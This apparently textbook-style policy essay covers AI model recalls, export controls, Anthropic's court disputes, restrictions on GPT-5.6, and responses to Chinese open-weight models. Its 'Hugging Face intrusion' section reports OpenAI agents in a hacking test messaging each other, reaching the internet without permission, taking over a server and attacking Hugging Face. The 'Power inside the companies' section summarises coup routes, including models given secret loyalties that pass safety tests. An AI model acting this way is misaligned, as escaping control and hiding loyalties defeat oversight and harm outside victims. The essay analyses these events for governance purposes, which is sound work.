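Both grounds for the order have weaknesses. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer rather than the model, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control remote access. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but calls a worldwide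 licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

Nobody outside the government knew how serious a weakness had to be to trigger such an order, or what would get it lifted. Other developers could not tell whether they might be next. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

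### The supply-chain-risk dispute

The government and Anthropic were already fighting in court, so some observers suspected that the government had singled the company out. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the president and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. They told federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even outside their military work.

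Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim." Lin found that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her view that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics.

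A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the type of risk the law was written for (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling also remained in effect. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing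 is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. Officials had received a report and lifted the controls after 18 days, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to ruin the company. But a government that publishes neither its order nor its criteria cannot easily show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

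The dispute also complicates the idea that governments watch companies, because Anthropic was trying to limit what a government could do with its model, as one of Hurwicz's guards might. Many people will be glad that somebody refused to assist mass surveillance, but uneasy that a private company got to decide.

### The restrictions on OpenAI

The Trump administration intervened with OpenAI two weeks after it did with Anthropic. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first such request before an American launch. The next day OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not that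 the government would approve each customer. The administration's rules for choosing customers were unclear. By 8 July it had lifted the restrictions, after tests by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but a company whose main rival has just gone offline may find such a request hard to refuse. Informal requests are also harder to check than orders. Anthropic's customer had a letter it could challenge in court, while a business that OpenAI left off the list of 20 had no such document.

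Supporters of closed models can fairly say that the June recall worked. One company removed a model from general use within hours, which nobody could have done with Kimi K3. Supporters of open models can reply that hundreds of millions of people lost a tool because of one unpublished letter about a weakness found in many other models. The value of being able to withdraw a model therefore depends on the judgment of whoever can do it. Governments and developers who want to be able to recall models need to build checks on that power before a recall is needed, because there will be no time to do so then.

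### Power inside the companies

A company that watches its users can also abuse its position. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They set out three routes:

- The leaders of a government or an army replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone at an AI company gives its models a secret loyalty. The models pass their safety tests, the government or army puts them to work, and they later act for that person.
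- A few insiders keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until nobody can resist them.

All three routes remove people who could refuse. Suppose a plot needs 100 officials and officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 77%. In Hurwicz's terms, automation leaves fewer possible intervenors.

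The scenarios assume AI far more capable than people at several of these tasks, and none of the events of 2026 comes close to a coup. The scenarios are still useful for judging safeguards, because each route to a coup needs a different one. Outside auditors might find a hidden loyalty if they can study the weights and the training data. Insiders with exclusive access are a problem even if the model is honest, so Davidson and colleagues propose sharing its abilities with several independent groups. Governments can also buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Anthropic had announced its restrictions in the Pentagon dispute, so they were the opposite of a secret loyalty, as Henderson pointed out in her dissent.

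### The Hugging Face intrusion

Outsiders know little about unreleased models, as became clear in July 2026 when two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend the attack. It was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards off, and they attacked Hugging Face while searching for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) says that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI's later technical report attributes most of the activity to the prototype.

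OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May a team noticed agents, copies of a model working on tasks, leaving one another messages on an internal software server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the colleagues on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of the server. It took the server offline, repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

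The agents got out again on 8 July through another flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. Without knowing who was responsible, it told the police and then published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made its own announcement on 21 July. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

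Some of this happened while GPT-5.6 was restricted. OpenAI's agents first took control of the internal server on 26 June, the day the company launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers. The government was checking who could use that model, but the more serious danger came from an unreleased one, which rules that begin at release would not have covered.

OpenAI was also slower than Hugging Face, its victim, to explain what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with the brief update OpenAI had given by then. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and it asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their conclusions. This is more scrutiny than most companies accept, although OpenAI chose the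 reviewers.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the intrusion as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their strongest models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report certain serious incidents, but only those outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it need not report a repeat. The bill would also give one official the kind of power that caused the trouble in June.

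### Published criteria and court review

With published criteria, companies would know in advance what gets a model withdrawn, and outsiders could see whether the government treats companies alike. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to show the government new models before release. Officials had not finished the standards when the restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended in July. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, but it does not limit what the federal government may do. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, on grounds and by a procedure set out in the act. The Commission's enforcement powers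 began in August 2026.

Criteria fail when they are too vague to decide a real case. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate techniques for getting around safeguards. The scale measures how much ability a technique adds to existing tools, how many types of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures. It might score high on the last two, since it involved a fairly ordinary request. If the scores out of five were 1, 1, 5 and 4, the average would be a middling 2.75, but multiplying them would give 20 out of a possible 625, which looks trivial. The outcome of a dispute can therefore depend on a formula that the companies have not yet agreed on and have an interest in making lenient.

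The law lets courts review these government decisions, but the strength of that review varies. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the statute behind one of the Pentagon's labels gave Anthropic 60 days to petition the appeals court in Washington. The Export Control Reform Act allows less review. It exempts most decisions made under it from the general law on reviewing federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

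Courts are also slow and often defer to the government on security. Judge Lin's decision came six months after the first order in the supply-chain dispute, which is ten times as long as the June controls lasted. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two later formed the majority. Judges could help more in short disputes if the law required officials to state their evidence at the start and made orders expire after a few days unless a court extended them.

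### Evaluators, separate decisions and whistleblowers

An independent evaluator can tell a court or the public whether a danger is real. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the letter, so its independence depends on how much freedom the secretary allows it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not answer to the US government, had also tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

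Evaluators that a company hires have the corresponding weakness, because they depend on the company for access and often for money. California requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

Separating testing from release decisions stops the people who want to launch a product from judging its safety. DeepSeek says it does this, and OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee on its board. California requires large developers to describe their internal governance but not to separate these jobs. A separate committee is of little use if nobody tells it about problems. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. The decision in that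 case was also about whether to stop a test, and a company that seeks independent judgment only before release will leave such decisions to whoever is on call.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a committee overlooks or conceals. Since August 2026, EU rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act. The California act protects employees who work on the gravest risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection is narrow because the act defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An employee who found that a chief executive was quietly using a model to gain political influence might not be protected. The act may not survive, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December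 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

A potential whistleblower also has to recognise that something is wrong. The OpenAI staff who saw odd messages on a server had no obvious scandal to report. Clear internal rules on what counts as an incident would probably have helped them more than legal protection.

### Rivals and open weights

Competitors have the skill to test one another's models and a motive to publicise the faults they find. Amazon found the weakness in Fable, though its motives were mixed, since it is Anthropic's largest investor, sells access to Claude and develops competing models. Competition also lets customers switch. In June they could move to OpenAI, but within two weeks the government was choosing the first customers for OpenAI's newest model as well. American companies can discipline one another, but the same government can give orders to all of them. Competition law punishes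 some abuses by dominant companies, but it cannot guarantee that several companies will remain at the frontier.

Open weights are the only remedy here that works without permission from an American company or official. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* describes start-ups taking open models more seriously after the June suspension. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so lower prices and better Chinese models probably explain more of the fall than fear of a shutdown does.

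The July intrusion is a better example, because Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2, an open model, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack. A victim without an open model would have depended on help from companies with closed models, one of which was responsible for the attack. Hugging Face added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Law in the United States and Europe generally allows developers to publish model weights but does not require them to. An open model can protect users from a shutdown, but they cannot learn from it what a laboratory is doing with an unreleased prototype. Open release can also increase misuse, and it leaves victims without an operator to hold responsible. Artzi considers having such an operator a real advantage of closed models. Open release may also become a weaker check just as models become more powerful. Ethan Mollick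 of the University of Pennsylvania told Hürriyet that if models like Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them open either. Governments may also restrict the use of foreign open-weight models.

### Questions to ask of an oversight arrangement

Readers can test any proposal for controlling a closed model with the questions below. The answers are for the order of June 2026.

1. **Who can withdraw the model, and who can overrule them?** The commerce secretary could in effect force a withdrawal with one letter. A court could have overruled him, but the controls ended first.
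2. **Do they have to give reasons and apply published criteria?** They did not. The letter gave no details, and Anthropic said on the day that the government had offered it only verbal evidence of the weakness.
3. **Can anyone check the facts without relying on the parties to the dispute?** Only to a small extent. Amazon had an interest in the company, Anthropic ran the comparison with other models, and CAISI answered to the secretary.
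4. **Does the measure fit the danger?** It fitted badly. The order left Fable's weakness available to Americans, and only Anthropic's decision to cut off everyone closed it to them.
5. **How soon can somebody correct a mistake, and who pays in the meantime?** The correction took 18 days of private negotiation, and customers bore much of the cost, with no part in the talks.
6. **Would the public have found out?** Yes, because Anthropic announced the order the same evening. A company that preferred to stay on good terms with the government could have blamed a technical fault.
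7. **Does the arrangement cover models that nobody has released?** The order concerned two models already in use. That same month OpenAI's unreleased prototype was taking over a server, and neither its leaders nor the government understood what was happening.

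## Responding to models published in another country

A government can ban companies in its territory from publishing a model and can force a hosted model offline, as the US government in effect did with Claude in June 2026. But it cannot recall a file that a foreign company has already put on the internet.

Raschka's December rankings suggest that one country's ban on publishing weights would change little. Attackers would still have had Moonshot's K3.1 Pro if the United States had imposed a ban, or Amazon's Ergo if China had done so instead, and Ergo trails the best closed models by only 12 weeks more than K3.1 Pro does.

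The harm can also occur in a third country. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A law against Korean companies using DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker.

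A government responding to a model published abroad has to act on someone it can reach, such as its own companies, the foreign developer's suppliers, or the developer's government.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using or hosting listed models | Domestic employers and cloud companies | Criminals, foreign hosts and private copies |
| Trade blacklist or sanctions | The developer's suppliers and paying customers | People who download the weights for free |
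| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Limits on chips and remote computing | Developers training their next model | Models already published |
| Action against distillation | Developers that copy closed models | Developers that don't, and data already collected |
| Mandatory testing | Domestic developers, and foreign ones that want to sell in the country | Foreign developers that don't |
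| Support for domestic open models | Businesses that want a cheap model of their own | Attackers, who can use the new models too |

### Banning use and hosting

The American debate became urgent when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings, which would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, reports that other proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

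Dario Amodei objected that a ban on business use would not stop the people he worried about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ransomware gang would ignore a ban that a hospital would obey. In the statement that Anthropic published, he worried more that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than America's and use them for war or repression. A rule about open weights would not prevent this, because the government could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army.

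The case for a ban that works through hosts and employers is better than this reply suggests:

1. Few people can run a model of K3's size themselves, so most use it at work or rent it from a cloud company.
2. American employers and cloud companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose in court.
3. A law that made them liable would therefore end most American use of the model, even though the file stayed online.
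4. Attackers who rented the model from an American host would have to find another.

This argument is right about ordinary use but weak about attackers, who can rent from a host abroad or use stolen accounts. The FBI also found that attackers using Artex favoured DeepSeek's cheap Flash models over the largest ones. Defenders would lose access to useful models too, since a ban might have covered the Chinese GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face relied on in July. A ban on hosting would therefore probably reduce defenders' use more than attackers'.

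Its supporters also want to keep the economy from depending on a rival. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Despite a congressional warning in 2012, American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committee thinks models could be harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them, then build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

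The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can often replace a model by changing software, although the committee says this may take months. A downloaded copy also keeps working if its developer stops supplying new ones. But the buyer may not know that it has a Chinese model, which makes a ban hard to obey and enforce.

Officials have since considered a milder measure. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure would help customers and investigators. But a company can disclose only what it knows, so the rule would work only if suppliers recorded which model each product came from.

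### Blacklists, sanctions and procurement

The Commerce Department's Entity List is less effective against open weights than its reputation suggests. Companies need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a listed firm, but someone who downloads the firm's public model files sends it nothing. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2, is on the list and still publishes its models.

In September 2026, according to the House report, an American frontier developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had left open whether open models would match April's big advances on the usual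 schedule. On this evidence, Zhipu's model did so while the company was on a blacklist.

Treasury sanctions would go further, since they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. They would affect large firms most. The House report notes that new Chinese licences require some big commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and sanctions could block those agreements. A small company that downloads a free model and never contacts the developer would be much harder to reach.

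A procurement ban has a narrower aim and a better chance of achieving it. A government knows what it buys, can write conditions into contracts and has good reason to keep a rival's model out of military systems. Contractors may also drop the model from their other work to avoid running two systems. The ban does not stop an attacker outside the government's supply chain from using the model.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that as of mid-October the US government had blacklisted no developer over distillation and issued no comprehensive policy on it. The United States responded mainly with procurement bans, technical defences by the companies, and efforts to build competing models. The House report of 20 November groups its recommendations under five headings, none of which is a general ban. The most important measure to take effect by early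 December concerned computing power.

### Limiting chips and remote computing

Amodei prefers to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than America's. He also argues that slowing the training of Chinese models helps against misuse, because American law cannot regulate those models once they exist.

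Until November 2026, a Chinese laboratory could avoid the limits on chip imports by renting NVIDIA chips in a data centre abroad. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In early December, Congress was also weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

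The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A simple calculation suggests that this would give defenders about three more months on average, provided that no other developer released a comparable model in the meantime. Suppose each new model is three months behind the closed frontier at release, and the frontier advances steadily. With a release every six months, the newest model is three to nine months behind, or six on average. With a release every twelve months, it is three to fifteen months behind, or nine on average.

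The rule leaves K3.1 Pro and every earlier model available, and it doesn't affect laboratories that can manage with Chinese or smuggled chips. Data centre owners in other countries bear part of the cost because they lose customers.

Chip limits can slow a laboratory's research, but they may also encourage it to release its models openly. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next models, and that publishing the weights lets others run the models for users. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, adds that developers around the world then improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of hardware.

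### The distillation dispute

Much of the anger in July concerned how Chinese companies had trained their models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration was weighing sanctions on laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Amodei thinks distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow, and that it brings China within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

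The companies that signed the July letter defending open weights replied that distillation is an ordinary technique and that policymakers should not confuse it with unlawful misappropriation. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for misappropriation, and they rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material, according to the think tank CEPA.

These positions are closer than the argument suggested. Amodei also wants targeted measures, and nobody in the dispute defends fake accounts. The disagreement is about the facts. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale extraction in September, and the House report says major developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. That conclusion is harder to establish than the fraudulent access, because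 measuring the effect on a model such as K3 would require comparing it with a version trained without the extracted data, which only Moonshot could easily do.

The operators of closed models can act without a new law. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which could let them extract the model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its models. Such defences make copying harder, but they do not affect outputs that a company has already collected, or training data that American firms sell to Chinese developers, which the House report also mentions. They also give operators more reason to identify and monitor honest users.

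Stopping distillation completely would slow Chinese closed models as much as open ones, so measures against it address competition and theft more than the publication of weights.

### Testing every capable model, and building alternatives

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for models from any country, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. A Tech Policy Press commentary takes a similar position. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt them from rules on reducing risk.

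Governments can test a foreign model before its weights are released, as Britain and the United States did with K3, but those testers had no power to delay the release. A national rule could require cloud companies to offer only models that have passed testing, which would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate if it wanted American customers. The rule would not stop a developer that didn't need those customers from publishing its weights anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China would have to agree to it. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, which threaten China too.

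The US and China at least have a channel for such talks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions that the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a way to notify each other of incidents. A shared test of models' biological abilities would be a much more modest agreement than a joint ban on open weights and would need less trust.

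Supporting domestic open models is the response with the fewest opponents. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The House report's first recommendation is also an American alternative, because it found none that competes at the price and performance customers want. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after that report.

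A good open American model would reduce dependence on China without forbidding anything, but it would not reduce misuse. If it were better than K3.1 Pro at hacking, it would give attackers a more capable tool, so a government that pays for open models has to decide how their developers should test them before release.

### Published material and export law

American export regulations generally do not apply to published software and technology, meaning those made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Once anyone has lawfully posted a model's weights this way, an American can usually send them abroad without a licence.

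The Biden administration kept this exception when it tried to control weights directly. Its January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of some of the strongest closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, excluded models whose weights were public. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries other than America's closest allies an incentive to turn to open models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

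The exception makes some sense, because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would burden exporters and protect nobody. Controls have to apply before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model, America's chokepoints are chips and access to American closed models.

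Sanctions have a similar gap. Since 1988, the main American law on economic emergencies has barred the president from blocking trade in "information or informational materials". Courts have not settled whether model weights qualify.

### Whether weights are speech

If weights are speech, the First Amendment of the US Constitution also limits what the government can do. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal court held that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech.

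A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one, in 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. It was unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without a firm deadline or adequate court review.

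*Bernstein* is often cited for more than it settled. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before those judges could decide. The panel had also confined its reasoning to source code. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but neither case concerned model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read.

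Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression, so the government would need an exceptionally good reason to restrict them.

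Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights themselves, because hardly anyone publishes them for others to read, but it is weaker when researchers publish a model to show how a method works. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still treat a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which invites a court challenge.

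Because it is unclear whether weights are speech, Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include the protections required for speech. Following *Bernstein*, that would mean clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court. The June order against Claude lacked published criteria, so these protections would be worth having even if the Constitution does not require them.

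The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not rely on them from Beijing, but its American users might be able to. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. An American university that wanted to study K3 could cite that case against a ban on downloading the model, though it would still have to persuade a court that model weights are protected speech, as printed material is.

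### What China wants

The Chinese government could stop most of these releases itself. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster notes that Xi then called for "security and controllability" and for measures against loss of control. Many observers took the call for openness as an endorsement of open weights. In Webster's reading, Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

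He says China gains from openness because Chinese technology becomes part of products around the world, start-ups attract money and talent, and cheap models undercut the American companies that benefit from chip controls. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end this openness, because anyone who used a model to organise protests would still have to reach people over heavily monitored networks. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end it. Mark Witzke, a scholar of technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might come to judge models like Mythos too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

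By then, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), China's commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as barring public release.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a draft list of 40 additions to China's export catalogue. The AI controls are partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies could not export 14 of the 40 technologies at all and would need approval to export the other 26. The banned technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. DIGITIMES's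 *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft targets the highest-ranked models.

AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts hosted access and anything already public, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Those exports would still need a licence, so the state could apparently refuse permission for some future releases. The draft is almost the reverse of American practice, in which published weights are not subject to export control and the June order restricted a hosted service. If the draft becomes law, a Chinese developer with a very strong model may find it easier to sell access abroad than to publish the weights.

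The ministry took comments until 15 November, with final rules to follow. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that one part has applied since 16 October and requires exporters to register certain transfers in advance. Despite the draft, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now.

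### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some duties, such as preparing certain technical documents. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

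A common rule of thumb puts the calculations at six for each weight in use and each token of training text. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³, or 16 trillion tokens.

Moonshot trained its much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro has probably passed the threshold. Even if such a model is open-weight, its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

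These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An order from the Commission to withdraw a model would affect Moonshot's own European service, and pressure on European hosts might limit commercial use, but copies already downloaded would remain. A developer with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore a fine. Other developers may avoid the rules by excluding Europeans, as Meta did with Llama 4, whose licence grants no rights to people and companies based in the EU. European firms that comply with the licence then cannot use the model, though anyone willing to breach it can still download a copy.

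### Countries that depend on other people's models

Most governments will never train a frontier model, so they have to choose whose to use. Just Security expects them to build on open models and adapt them to their own languages and laws. It warns that if American open releases ended, these governments would turn to Chinese models. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model. In a foreword to a report by the Tony Blair Institute, the Ukrainian government explains that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box".

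Events in 2026 gave these countries reason to distrust both suppliers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) found that improvised decisions such as the June order weakened Washington's effort to persuade allies to build on American AI. The Chinese draft followed in October. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS writes that the draft may mark a shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights, which could affect governments and companies abroad that rely on them.

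Relying on open weights is still much safer than relying on a hosted service. If Beijing stopped all new releases, a ministry running K3.1 Pro on its own machines could keep using it but would get no newer models. Its copy would fall further behind the frontier each month, which would matter little for translating documents but would be a serious problem for defending a network against attackers with newer tools.

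Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together such countries can preserve some choice. For instance, they could share the cost of computing power and of testing foreign models. A single country can do less, but without waiting for the others it can store copies of the best open models while they are available and secure enough chips to run them.
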